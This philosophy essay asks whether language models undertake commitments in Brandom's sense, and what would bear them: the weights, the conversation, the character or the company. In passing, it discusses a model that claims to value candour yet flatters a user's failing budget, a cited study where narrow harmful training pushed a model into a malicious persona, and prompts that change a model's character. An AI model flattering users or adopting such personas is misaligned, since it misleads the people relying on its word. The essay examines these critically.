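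The same is true of models. Copies of one model behaved differently in the letter game once they had different histories. A panel of three judges is a much better check if one of them has seen the company's invoices than if all three only reread the manager's paragraph. Some mistakes would survive because every copy would make them whatever evidence it saw. Kripke had trouble with errors that an entire community shares, and a group of copies is especially prone to them. But in practice models work among people, who can notice such errors from outside the group.

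So shared training does not prevent a group of models from being a community. The letter game lacks anything like correction, because no agent in it treats another's choice as a mistake. Models that criticize one another's answers come closer to correction, since they can object, give reasons and reply to objections. A panel of such models has most of what a conversation needs for its participants to keep score on one another.

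A model grader has much less authority than a professor over the standard it applies. If professors everywhere began to count crossed-out answers, students would stop crossing them out, and the rules of exams would have changed. If three model graders did the same, the university would conclude that it needed better graders. This is partly a fact about universities, and it could change. A university that let the marks stand and told its students to adapt would give the graders some of the authority professors now have.

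## Whether a model undertakes commitments or is only scored

On Brandom's account, speakers undertake a commitment by doing something that makes it proper for others to attribute the commitment to them. Users often attribute commitments to language models. Omar kept a score for the model that advised him on his bakery, and many people have told a chatbot that it said the opposite a minute ago. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied how users hold chatbots accountable for their errors. If such attributions are proper, models undertake commitments and are not only scored. Otherwise, there must be some condition on undertaking a commitment that models do not meet.

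Brandom's definition doesn't specify that condition. Scorekeepers also judge whether an attribution is proper, and they disagree about models. Philosophers have proposed several conditions, which we can test on some clear cases. The friend who promised to be candid without meaning it is bound by his promise, and the recruit who was drunk when he took the shilling is bound by his enlistment. The parrot, the pocket calculator and the wine are not bound by anything. A condition is bad if it gets any of these cases wrong, or if it only restates that models are not the kind of thing that can have commitments, since that is the point in dispute.

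### Statistics and reasons

In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) endorses the article named in his title. He argues that a speaker must respond to the norms of inference, which govern what follows from what, as norms. On this view, training teaches a model only which words typically follow which others. He thinks models have therefore learned norms of a different kind, rather than learning the norms of inference badly or in part. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack the commitments. Similarly, a wedding guest who pronounces two friends married says the right words but has no power to marry anyone.

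Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives much the same account of the mechanism but draws a different conclusion from it. A model that has written that whales are mammals is likely to write next that they are warm-blooded, because the two claims often occur together in its training text. Leighton thinks tracking such connections is enough to take part in inference, however the model does it.

What people usually say can differ from what follows from the premises. Suppose a novelist tells a model that in her book the French government has moved to Lyon, and asks where the president should be living. A model that had learned only which words usually accompany "French president" would answer Paris, but any decent current model will answer Lyon. Even if this is still statistics with more of the context included, it is hard to see how statistics that depend on everything relevant to the answer differ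 from inference.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a much harder case. It collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. One asks how quickly axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The researchers specified quantities such as the axion's mass and speed, which made the answer a number nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, answered 49 of the 50 correctly with web access and 46 without it. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so a few answers may have leaked. But for most of the problems, presumably no text contained the problem followed by its answer, and the model had to derive the answer from the problem.

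Sambrotta could correctly reply that this is only accord with the norms of inference, however many answers are correct. But that reply no longer depends on statistics. Nora learned "red" as connections between her nerve cells grew stronger or weaker, and a description of that process wouldn't mention reasons either. Brandom's objection to regularism is that a norm is not the same thing as a regularity. It doesn't follow that nothing with regular workings can be subject to norms, since that would rule out people too.

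Whether a model undertakes commitments therefore depends on what it means to respond to a norm *as* a norm. Sambrotta points out that adults who correct a child hold her answerable for what she said, and don't merely sort her noises into good and bad. He is right about children, but this describes the adults' attitude, and many users take the same attitude to models. To respond to a norm as a norm, the speaker herself would have to treat departures from it as mistakes, in her own speech and in other people's.

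### Keeping score on others

Brandom's speakers keep score on others and are scored by them. One episode in the study by Chandra and colleagues may look like a first step toward scorekeeping by the agents. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the agents' answers revealed that two of the test problems hadn't fully specified their conventions. The answer key allows for the choices the agents made.

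This is weak evidence of scorekeeping. The agents' task was to solve the problems, not criticize them, and the researchers decided which answers the key would accept. Students who read an exam question differently can reveal that it is ambiguous without any of them noticing.

To test whether a model keeps score, someone would have to give it an expert's derivation and ask which step is wrong and which of the expert's later claims depend on it. Models already do much of this when they mark homework or review code. Zheng and colleagues also found that models can work out what a speaker may assert, given what she believes. *Asymmetric Communication* holds that none of this is scorekeeping, because only people determine whether a claim is correct or justified. But Brandom describes scorekeeping as a series of steps, so anything that reliably carries them out is keeping score, whether or not anyone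 defers to the result.

This condition is too easy to meet. The program that He and colleagues built can find everything that depended on a withdrawn premise, probably more reliably than Leo or Ruth would. But nobody would hold the program to a claim, because it only keeps score for everyone in the conversation and makes no claims of its own. Knowing what others are committed to may be necessary for having commitments, but it isn't sufficient. The score must also include the speaker's own commitments, and it must make some difference to her when somebody crosses out an entry.

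### Liability to sanction

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) place two conditions on assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the speaker must be liable to sanction. The villagers in Brandom's example could beat an offender or bar him from the next festival, but it is less obvious how anyone could sanction a language model.

Retraining is the most drastic possible sanction for a model. If a model keeps giving bad financial advice, its developer can adjust the weights until it stops. But a watchmaker also adjusts a slow watch without punishing it. A sanction is directed at someone for something they did, and it is partly meant to be anticipated, so that people can act differently to avoid it. Retraining works just as well if the model never connects the change with the bad advice.

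Retraining also doesn't help Omar. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* stresses that commitments in speech are directed, that is, they hold between particular speakers. If Leo tells Sam that the soup is vegetarian and it isn't, Sam is the one who can complain and Leo is the one who has to answer. If a company adjusts its model next spring, when Omar may no longer be using it, that doesn't resolve his complaint against whoever or whatever gave him the figures.

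Loss of trust is a better candidate. It is the only penalty in Brandom's rules, where a speaker who can't meet a proper challenge no longer entitles anyone to repeat her claim. Omar can impose this penalty by refusing to take the model's word about profits. People aren't sanctioning a thermometer when they stop trusting it because it gives wrong readings. The difference is that someone has to repair the thermometer or check it against another one before people trust it again, whereas Maya regained her standing herself by reading out the label on the carton. A model can sometimes do the same by showing its working or finding a source. If liability to sanction means being able to lose one's entitlement in a conversation and win it back with reasons, current models meet the condition, though some do so much better than others.

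Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, think there are reasons to doubt that chatbots can apologize at all. Among moral agents, an apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, whereas they think chatbots produce the words of an apology only because people say such things. Alnasser and colleagues' finding that most apologetic replies kept the original claim makes the apologies look hollow. But repairing trust doesn't obviously require remorse. If the model tells Omar that it got the opening days wrong, corrects every figure that depended on them and gets the next ones right, he has good grounds for relying on it again, and the word "sorry" adds very little to those grounds.

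One could object that losing an entitlement is a sanction only if whoever loses it minds. The man the villagers barred from the festival presumably wanted to go. If sanctions have to hurt, only something that cares what happens to it can be sanctioned.

### Caring

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Almotahari (2025) develops this remark into an argument in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He starts from the British philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is normally cooperative, so speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari argues that this cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what one's listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. An assertion that passes on knowledge does so partly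 because the speaker has this respect. Liars lack it, but they exploit their ability to cooperate. Almotahari concludes that something incapable of discursive respect can't make assertions.

To show that models are incapable of it, he asks what people would owe them otherwise. Respect within a joint activity calls for respect in return, since without it one party is freeloading. Suppose a man at a train station asks a stranger whether she needs help finding something. As she starts to explain, he tells her that he was just curious and wishes her luck. He has treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab while a model is in the middle of a reply owes it nothing, so, Almotahari reasons, the model never had discursive respect for the user. (Some people tell him that they feel they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them to players who hate hurting a virtual dog although they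 know it isn't real.)

The argument assumes that anyone who shows this kind of respect has a claim to receive it in return. But a volunteer at an information desk might not mind when people wander off halfway through her answer. Wandering off would then be fine, but she would still have been trying to help. Almotahari could reply that she has a claim and has waived it, while a model has no claim to waive. He suggests that they differ in vulnerability, because disregard can make a person "feel small" and may even harm her.

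That is plausible as an account of what people owe one another. But the disposition Almotahari defined doesn't include vulnerability. It consists only of giving weight to the listener's goal and acting on it. A system with no feelings to hurt could have that disposition, and people might then owe it nothing even though it was cooperating. Almotahari could rule this out by making vulnerability part of respect from the start. Models would then lack respect, but for a reason unrelated to how they treat their listeners.

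He also mentions the common observation that training rewards plausible text regardless of the facts. This fairly describes pre-training, but developers now also reward models for writing programs that pass tests and proofs that a checker accepts.

Almotahari also doubts that models understand what it is for a sentence to be true. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort final chess positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not have the concept of winning. Similarly, Almotahari thinks that a speaker who grasps truth must know how to aim at it for a listener's sake. But a fact-checker who despises her readers and works only for the money still knows what it is for a sentence to be true. Almotahari would answer that she is at least capable of respecting them. Perhaps she is, but her skill at catching false sentences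 doesn't seem to depend on a capacity she never uses.

With commitments, there is a simpler reason to reject the requirement that one must care. A swindler who has never cared about anyone is still bound by the lease he signs, and he breaks it if he stops paying, even though people would be foolish to rely on his word. Haugeland's remark may explain some of the unease people feel about relying on a model's word.

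*Other Minds Problem Revisited at the Age of AI*, a 2026 conference abstract, similarly claims that a model can't commit itself because it has no social or existential stake in giving and asking for reasons. Here too, people can be bound when they have very little at stake. If a dying woman promises to say where she hid her will, her promise binds her although nobody can do much to her for breaking it. A defender could reply that she learned to make promises while she had a great deal at stake. That is surely true, but it is about how people acquire the ability to commit themselves. Showing that nothing could acquire it another way would take a further argument.

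### A position in the practice

*Asymmetric Communication*, by Enzo Fenoglio, defines undertaking a commitment as occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker bears the consequences of losing her entitlements. Fenoglio's argument therefore does not depend on something missing inside the model. He says he designed the criterion so that no behavior could show that a model meets it. When people and models exchange words, people decide what is correct and are accountable for the results, and an output has standing only if a person takes it up. He thinks this holds however capable the model is.

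This is partly right. In many places, a dealer can't hold a seventeen-year-old to a contract for a car, whatever she understands or does, because her position depends on a rule that other people keep. But legislators chose eighteen because of what most people can do by that age, and they could choose differently. If seventeen-year-olds turned out to be excellent at keeping contracts, that wouldn't give them the standing to make binding ones, but it would be a reason to grant it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in the practice. It is hard to see what could make that reasonable other than what the systems do.

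Another difficulty for his account is that if people confer standing by keeping score, then users who hold a model to what it has said seem to be conferring it. Fenoglio thinks these users are making a category mistake, like someone who asks what color Tuesday is. But he then has to explain why they are mistaken about the model when Ruth is not mistaken about Maya. He can't appeal to the model's behavior, because he has made behavior irrelevant, or to its lack of standing, because whether it has standing is supposed to depend on how people treat it.

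Fenoglio could say that too few people treat models as answerable, or that they don't do it seriously enough. That would be a good reason, since a single user can't give a model standing, any more than a single shopkeeper can make a banknote valuable. But it would be a fact about how people behave in 2026, and he wants a conclusion that doesn't depend on such facts.

The same problem affects his view that exchanges between models mean nothing until a person reads them. Two people can make a bet with nobody else listening. If two models can't, some difference between people and models must explain why. That difference can't be that people are always the ones who confer standing, because that is what needs explaining.

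Schlangen (2025) shows in lecture slides that arguments of this kind are easily reversed. Given the premise that assertion requires personhood, one can argue that models do not assert because they are not persons, or that they are persons because they do assert. The premise itself gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. (Schlangen's own view is that chatbots produce only "loose talk".) Undertaking a commitment may likewise require a position in the practice, but to exclude models, Fenoglio also has to show that they have no such position, and he mostly assumes this.

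### Views that grant models more

Brandom distinguishes sentience, the conscious awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to understand concepts and to give and ask for reasons. Ryan Simonelli (2026), in *Sapience without Sentience*, applies Brandom's theory to language models and argues that sapience could exist without sentience. This fits the theory well, because Brandom defines understanding a claim as knowing what it commits a speaker to and what would entitle her to it, without reference to feeling. But someone can understand a commitment without having it. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract may understand it better than the people who sign it, though only they are bound by it.

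Leighton thinks models respond to norms but don't own what they say. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for and gets an answer about the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologizes and tells him about the town's replica Eiffel Tower. But a speaker who owns her claims also recognizes them as hers, sees her mistakes as her own, understands what her reasons are for and bears the consequences. Leighton holds that models do none of this. Their outputs can function as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who build, deploy and use the models.

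Leighton's best evidence is that a model may contradict itself when a conversation is restarted from nothing. A model that has accepted that the capital of Australia is Canberra may say Sydney the next time. It may also reason to opposite answers to a moral dilemma before and after a reset, with no sign that it needs to reconcile them. Leighton doesn't think written-out reasoning or stored notes solve the problem, because the model would still have to identify the old text as its own, let it constrain what it does next, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict.

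These are good tests of whether a model acknowledges its commitments, but on Brandom's account people can undertake commitments without acknowledging them, as the recruit did. Leighton could answer that the recruit was able to acknowledge his enlistment once he sobered up, and that nothing can have a commitment if it could never acknowledge one. This seems right, and it would explain why the parrot isn't bound by its squawk. The important question is then whether a model can *ever* acknowledge a commitment. A model that withdraws its forecast when Omar mentions the closing days, explains where the forecast went wrong and works from the new figure has done most of what a bookkeeper does when she acknowledges a mistake. Leighton would say that the model lacks the bookkeeper's awareness of herself as the one who made the mistake, but people don't check for this before they accept her correction.

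Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert, and propose an intermediate status for them as "proto-assertors". Sambrotta compares this status to that of a child just beginning to learn a language, but objects that the child already has a partial grasp of the norms of inference, while a model has none. Chandra and colleagues' results make that objection hard to sustain, since it would be strange if a model could solve nearly all of their problems with no grasp of what follows from what.

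The comparison with a child has a different weakness. Sellars said that adults call a child's first noises words by courtesy and anticipation, and the anticipation is reasonable because the child will probably become a full speaker. A particular model isn't developing in this way, because its weights normally stay fixed after release. It is also far ahead of the child in some respects and behind her in others. At four, Nora couldn't have adapted a calculation from a physics paper, as a model can, but she remembered on Tuesday that she had promised on Monday to share her scooter.

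A speaker with intermediate status could be fully bound by some of the things it says and not at all by others, rather than half bound by all of them. A ten-year-old owes her brother an explanation if she breaks a promise to him, but no bank could hold her to a mortgage. Similarly, a model might be answerable for a sum it did three lines earlier, but not for an offer to check in next month if nothing about the offer will survive the conversation. This version of the proposal also fits Leighton's evidence better, because what happens after a reset counts heavily against commitments that are supposed to outlast a conversation, but much less against those that a model can meet or break within one.

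The independent philosopher Pete Wolfendale also places models somewhere in between. *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, a blog post that takes its title from his words, reports that he compares model outputs to rumors. A rumor may come from nobody in particular, but people can still understand it, question it and trace its source. Wolfendale thinks people differ from current models because others can ask people for reasons and reshape their views. His comparison works better for a model fresh from pre-training than for one talking to a user. Unlike a rumor, a model in conversation can respond to a correction or a request to explain its answer, though the change in what it says often doesn't last.

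### Stated values: descriptions or commitments

Suppose the café owner asks the model what matters to it, and it replies, "I value candor." She then pastes in the budget that can't cover her rent, and the model calls it a promising start. There are two ways to understand what has gone wrong, and an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows the difference. A man goes around a shop with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he picks up. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has taken margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can fix it by changing the word. But if "butter" is on the man's own list, the mistake is in what he took, and changing the list won't fix it.

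"I value candor" could be like the detective's record, a description of the model's dispositions, and the flattery would then be evidence that the description is false. Or it could be like the shopping list and set a standard for the model's replies, which the flattery violates.

| What happens | If the statement is a description | If the statement is a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The model flatters one user in a hundred | It is still roughly true | The model has breached it once |
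| The model later says that it doesn't value candor after all | The model has corrected it | The earlier flattery is still a breach |
| The café owner complains | She can ask for a more accurate description | She can ask for an honest opinion of her budget |

The descriptive reading is convenient for developers because they can measure how often a model flatters people. On that reading, a company could make a model's statement true either by reducing the flattery or by training the model to say only that it values candor most of the time, though the second would be of little use to the café owner.

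*Other Minds Problem Revisited at the Age of AI* uses a similar contrast, between avowing and reporting, from the philosopher Richard Moran. When people say what they believe or value, they are usually avowing it, which means they are making up their minds and standing behind the result rather than reporting something they have observed about themselves. The abstract argues that a model can't avow anything, so its statements about itself are only reports. Some evidence points in this direction. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, which suggests that part of what a model has learned about its values is information about a character.

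But unlike most reports, a model's statements about its values may change what they describe. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on replies that discuss its values and ethics greatly reduced its misbehavior, and other researchers have found that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. A model that has just written that it values candor may therefore be slightly more candid in its next reply. In this respect, the statement is less like a report than a resolution, which a person can make before living up to it.

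The café owner can learn a lot by quoting the model's words back to it. If it answers that it apparently values candor less than it thought, it is treating its statement as a description and correcting it. It might instead answer that the budget doesn't cover the rent and that it should have said so, which treats the statement as something it had to live up to. One answer of this second kind proves little, because models are trained toward replies that sound contrite, and the model may flatter her again two messages later. But suppose it keeps pointing out problems with her plans, even when she plainly wants praise. If it then flatters her again, she will have nearly as much reason to say it broke its word as she would with a friend.

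## Who would be bound: the model, the conversation, the character or the company

A commitment needs a bearer, something that undertook it and that people can later hold to it. If a friend breaks his promise to be candid, the café owner can complain to him the next day. If a language model breaks the same promise, she first has to work out what to complain to. The model's weights were running thousands of other conversations at the time, and her own conversation is over. The helpful character she talked to will be available tomorrow but will have no record of the budget, and the company that runs the model has never heard of her café.

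Philosophers have recently asked where in a language model a mind would be, if there is one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates and note that the answer also matters for responsibility, because people are responsible only for their own actions. But the answer may be different for commitments. An airline, for example, has no mind of its own but undertakes a commitment every time it sells a ticket.

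### The weights

Strictly speaking, a model is a mathematical function defined by its architecture and weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that users are talking to this function: it is abstract, it stays the same while a conversation changes, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to the next.

The last reason makes it especially hard to assign commitments to the weights. Suppose Omar's business partner separately asks the same model about the bakery and remembers to mention the closing days. The model tells Omar that the bakery will make $1,800 a month, and tells his partner that it will lose $1,080. If the weights were the speaker, they would be committed to both claims and entitled to neither. Over millions of conversations, they would contradict themselves on almost every subject, and nobody could usefully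 keep score of their commitments.

The weights can't correct a mistake either. Conversations don't change them, so they contain no record of what the model told Omar. A developer can retrain the model, but if the weights define the function, retraining produces a different function, and the developer has replaced what made the mistake rather than corrected it. People would naturally call it the same model with an update, just as someone remains the same person when she learns something, but unlike the model, she can usually remember what she used to say and take it back.

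The chips that do the computing are no better candidates for being bound by rules. Chalmers points out that successive steps of one conversation might run in New York, Texas and California, and that a single chip may be working on many conversations at once.

### The conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a quasi-agent to an online shopping cart. The cart runs on computers around the world and is not identical to any of them, but a shopper can put a kettle in it and find the kettle there later.

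Every entry on Omar's score for the model came from one conversation, so the conversation is a sensible candidate for what is bound. While it is open, the model can look back at what it wrote, withdraw its profit figure and correct the other figures that depended on it.

How much connects the steps of a conversation with a language model is disputed. The network runs once for each token, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one run to the next. He thinks this is too little for a lasting conversational partner, and calls the impression of one an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on stored results from earlier runs. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token of a text, it uses 64,000 such links to earlier runs. Some links of this kind carry something like a plan. For example, when researchers asked Claude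 for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the new line.

Beckmann and Butlin use this example against Chalmers. Some services switch to another model partway through a conversation, and the new model has to read the transcript and build its own internal states. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other, whereas Chalmers counts a single thread.

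For commitments, Chalmers's answer looks better. The model had told nobody about its plan to end on "rabbit", so nobody could complain when the plan disappeared. The claim about the bakery's profit is in the transcript, where the new model can read it and Omar can point to it. Similarly, a bookkeeper who takes over a client's file may say that her predecessor got the figures wrong, but the client will still expect her to fix them. That expectation, however, depends partly on both bookkeepers working for the same firm. If they were unconnected, the second would have no obligation to fix the first one's mistakes.

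A conversation can resume after Omar closes the window. If he has saved it and the company still runs the same model, the model rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states when it rereads the transcript. Omar could then come back after a month and get a retraction from something very close to whatever misinformed him. But the conversation has no money to refund, and it can't tell the bank that the letter was wrong unless someone has given the model access to Omar's email. Omar's only sanction is to stop trusting it.

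### The character

Users usually think they are talking to Claude or ChatGPT, a character with a name and a familiar manner, rather than to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin argue that some of these characters have a firm basis inside the model. They use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that people can recognize again and interpret as a character. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When later asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. The training had apparently moved it toward a malicious persona rather than just teaching it one harmful behavior.

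They also cite work which found that an internal signal tracking whether the model represents a claim as true depends on the persona the model has adopted. This gives some support to the view that the character is the one bound, since what a speaker is willing to stand by should be related to what it treats as true.

A character is well suited to general commitments. "I value candor" is supposed to hold in every conversation, and a speaker can live up to it without remembering having said it, as most honest people do. The forecast for Omar's bakery is different, because the character can't retract it without a record of it.

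The character can also change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' internal activity to move them away from their usual assistant character. In one role-play, Llama 3.3 70B ordinarily answered that it was both a large language model and an engineer, but after the alteration it denied being a language model. Users can sometimes change the character with a cleverly worded prompt.

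If only the character were bound, the promise of candor to the café owner would lapse whenever another character took over. People don't escape their promises this way. A man who becomes unrecognizable when angry is still bound by what he promised when calm. So if anything is bound by the promise, it has to be something that persists when the character changes.

### Can a fictional speaker owe a retraction?

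Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the character is fictional in the same sense as Sherlock Holmes. He accepts the common philosophical view that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, because no speaker intends anything by them, but he doesn't think this makes its users deluded. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe, an idea he takes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children agree that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, and its actual edges determine where it is safe to stand. Similarly, when a virtual assistant produces the sentence "The film starts at eight", the user is supposed to imagine that a character has told her so.

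Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play, and that she may not have wanted a colleague watching while she typed about her private life.

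People can learn from this kind of game. Mallory says that someone using a pocket calculator imagines asking it a question, and learns the answer because the display reliably matches the correct sum. Omar could use a model in the same way, as an instrument that he interprets by pretending that it speaks.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend Mallory's starting point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. But Mallory lists commitments, along with intentions and beliefs, as things that chatbots hardly ever have, so his account can't show that models have no commitments. It explains how people could sensibly talk to models that had no commitments.

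It also divides users into those who believe they are dealing with an agent and those who pretend to, but Omar may do neither. He knows the model isn't a person, and he isn't aware of imagining anything. He just thinks it told him what his bakery would earn.

If Mallory is right, though, and the forecast is wrong, the character can say within the game that it made a mistake. This is useful to Omar, because the new output is evidence that he should stop relying on the old one. But a fictional character can't owe him that retraction. Similarly, if a detective story puts a London station on the wrong street, the detective doesn't owe Londoners a correction, though the publisher might print one.

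Games can create real obligations, but these fall on the players. When a chess player is in check, the threat to the king is pretend, yet the player, not the piece, really has to respond. In Omar's game, the only player is Omar, unless the company also counts as one because it set up the game and invited him to play. Once he puts the forecast into a loan application, the bank can hold him to it, and he will want somebody real to complain to.

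### The company as the speaker

A press secretary's statement commits the government she works for. On the proxy account, a chatbot's output is likewise the speech of its principal, the person or organization it speaks for. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* lists the philosopher Philip Nickel among those who assign responsibility for a chatbot's speech to its owner. But in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) argues that systems that generate language can author original messages and are to a substantial degree "speech actants" themselves. He leaves open who is ultimately responsible.

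A company has advantages as the party bound. It outlasts any conversation, keeps records, and can publish corrections and pay refunds. But Sambrotta objects that in a typical exchange with a language model, nobody can clearly identify a principal who is responsible for the content. The press secretary passes on the government's view, whereas nobody at the company had a view about Omar's bakery. If he was using a planning app that one firm had built on another firm's model, each firm could blame the other. If he was running Qwen3-32B on his own laptop, Omar was the only person deploying it, so he would owe the retraction to himself.

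The objection shows that the proxy account can't cover every output. The objection is much weaker where a company offers a chatbot to answer questions about the company's own business, but even there the company may be unable to keep the commitment. A developer could refund the café owner's subscription, but it couldn't give her the candid opinion she wanted unless somebody read her budget.

If neither the model nor a principal is answerable, Omar may wonder why he should believe the forecast. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow Brandom in connecting responsibility with reasons for belief. They argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when their outputs can be reasons for belief. Almotahari mentions that models might avoid this problem by conveying knowledge as reliable clocks do. People learn the time from a clock without taking its word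 for it. But they can't pass a challenge on to the clock, as Leo could pass one on to Maya.

| Possible bearer | What it remembers | What it can retract | What it can repair | Possible sanction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing from conversations | Nothing | Nothing, though a developer can replace them | Retraining or retirement | They would be committed to contradictory claims |
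| One conversation | Its own text | Its own claims, while it is open or if someone reopens it | Figures and advice within it | Loss of the user's trust | It can end, and has little effect outside itself |
| Character | General values, and particular claims only from saved notes | Claims in the current text or notes | Its later behavior | Loss of its reputation among users | Another character can take over |
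| Company | Whatever it records | Anything it has published or adopted | Refunds, corrections and changes to the model | Damages and lost customers | It may have no view of the content, and some models have no company running them |

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

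British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

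Everyone involved dealt with the error without turning to the chatbot or needing it to retract anything. Moffatt kept a screenshot as the record, an employee admitted the error, and the airline had to pay for it.

The decision didn't depend on whether the chatbot had commitments of its own, so it doesn't show that the chatbot had none. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a business with a duty of care carelessly gave a customer misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. A misprinted timetable could meet those conditions. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page, and Air Canada hadn't explained what sort of chatbot it was.

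If a human employee had given the same advice, the airline would presumably have had to pay too, although the employee would certainly have asserted something. So a company can be liable whether or not anyone else has undertaken a commitment. The decision also carries little weight as legal analysis. Hedley (2024), in the mailing-list message *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially.

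### Three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI attached notices explaining the gap and revised 14 more manuscripts.

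By Brandom's rules, OpenAI's retraction was better than the one Omar got. Omar's model took back its claim about the profit but went on to promise the loan payments, whereas OpenAI withdrew both the faulty manuscript and the two that depended on it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the online collection keeps a history of corrections and removals.

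Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts, and it needed one of its own people to speak for it in public. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Dan Roberts, who leads research there, confirmed the withdrawal and promised to post any further corrections.

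By withdrawing the manuscripts, OpenAI treated them as mathematical claims for which it was answerable, although it had described them as raw research data and warned that some results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. A psychologist who publishes a pupil's worksheets as data doesn't withdraw one because the pupil got a sign wrong.

The proxy account fits this case fairly well, because the company chose what to publish. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, but a publisher can adopt a claim that nobody there thought of.

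It is more reasonable to say that a company answers for what it publishes or adopts as its own, and for the care it takes with the rest, than to treat everything its models produce as its own speech. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results and getting the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". If all such output were OpenAI's own speech, the company would have both announced the result and rejected it.

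The withdrawal doesn't show that the model had no commitments to retract, because publishers also withdraw the work of human authors. Retraction Watch reports that in November Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial containing nonexistent references, and its authors were clearly answerable for what they had written. The publisher had first asked them to explain the errors and found their replies unsatisfactory. OpenAI could similarly ask its model to explain a disputed step. If the explanation could determine whether a manuscript stayed up, the model would have some of an author's standing, even though the company would still post the notice.
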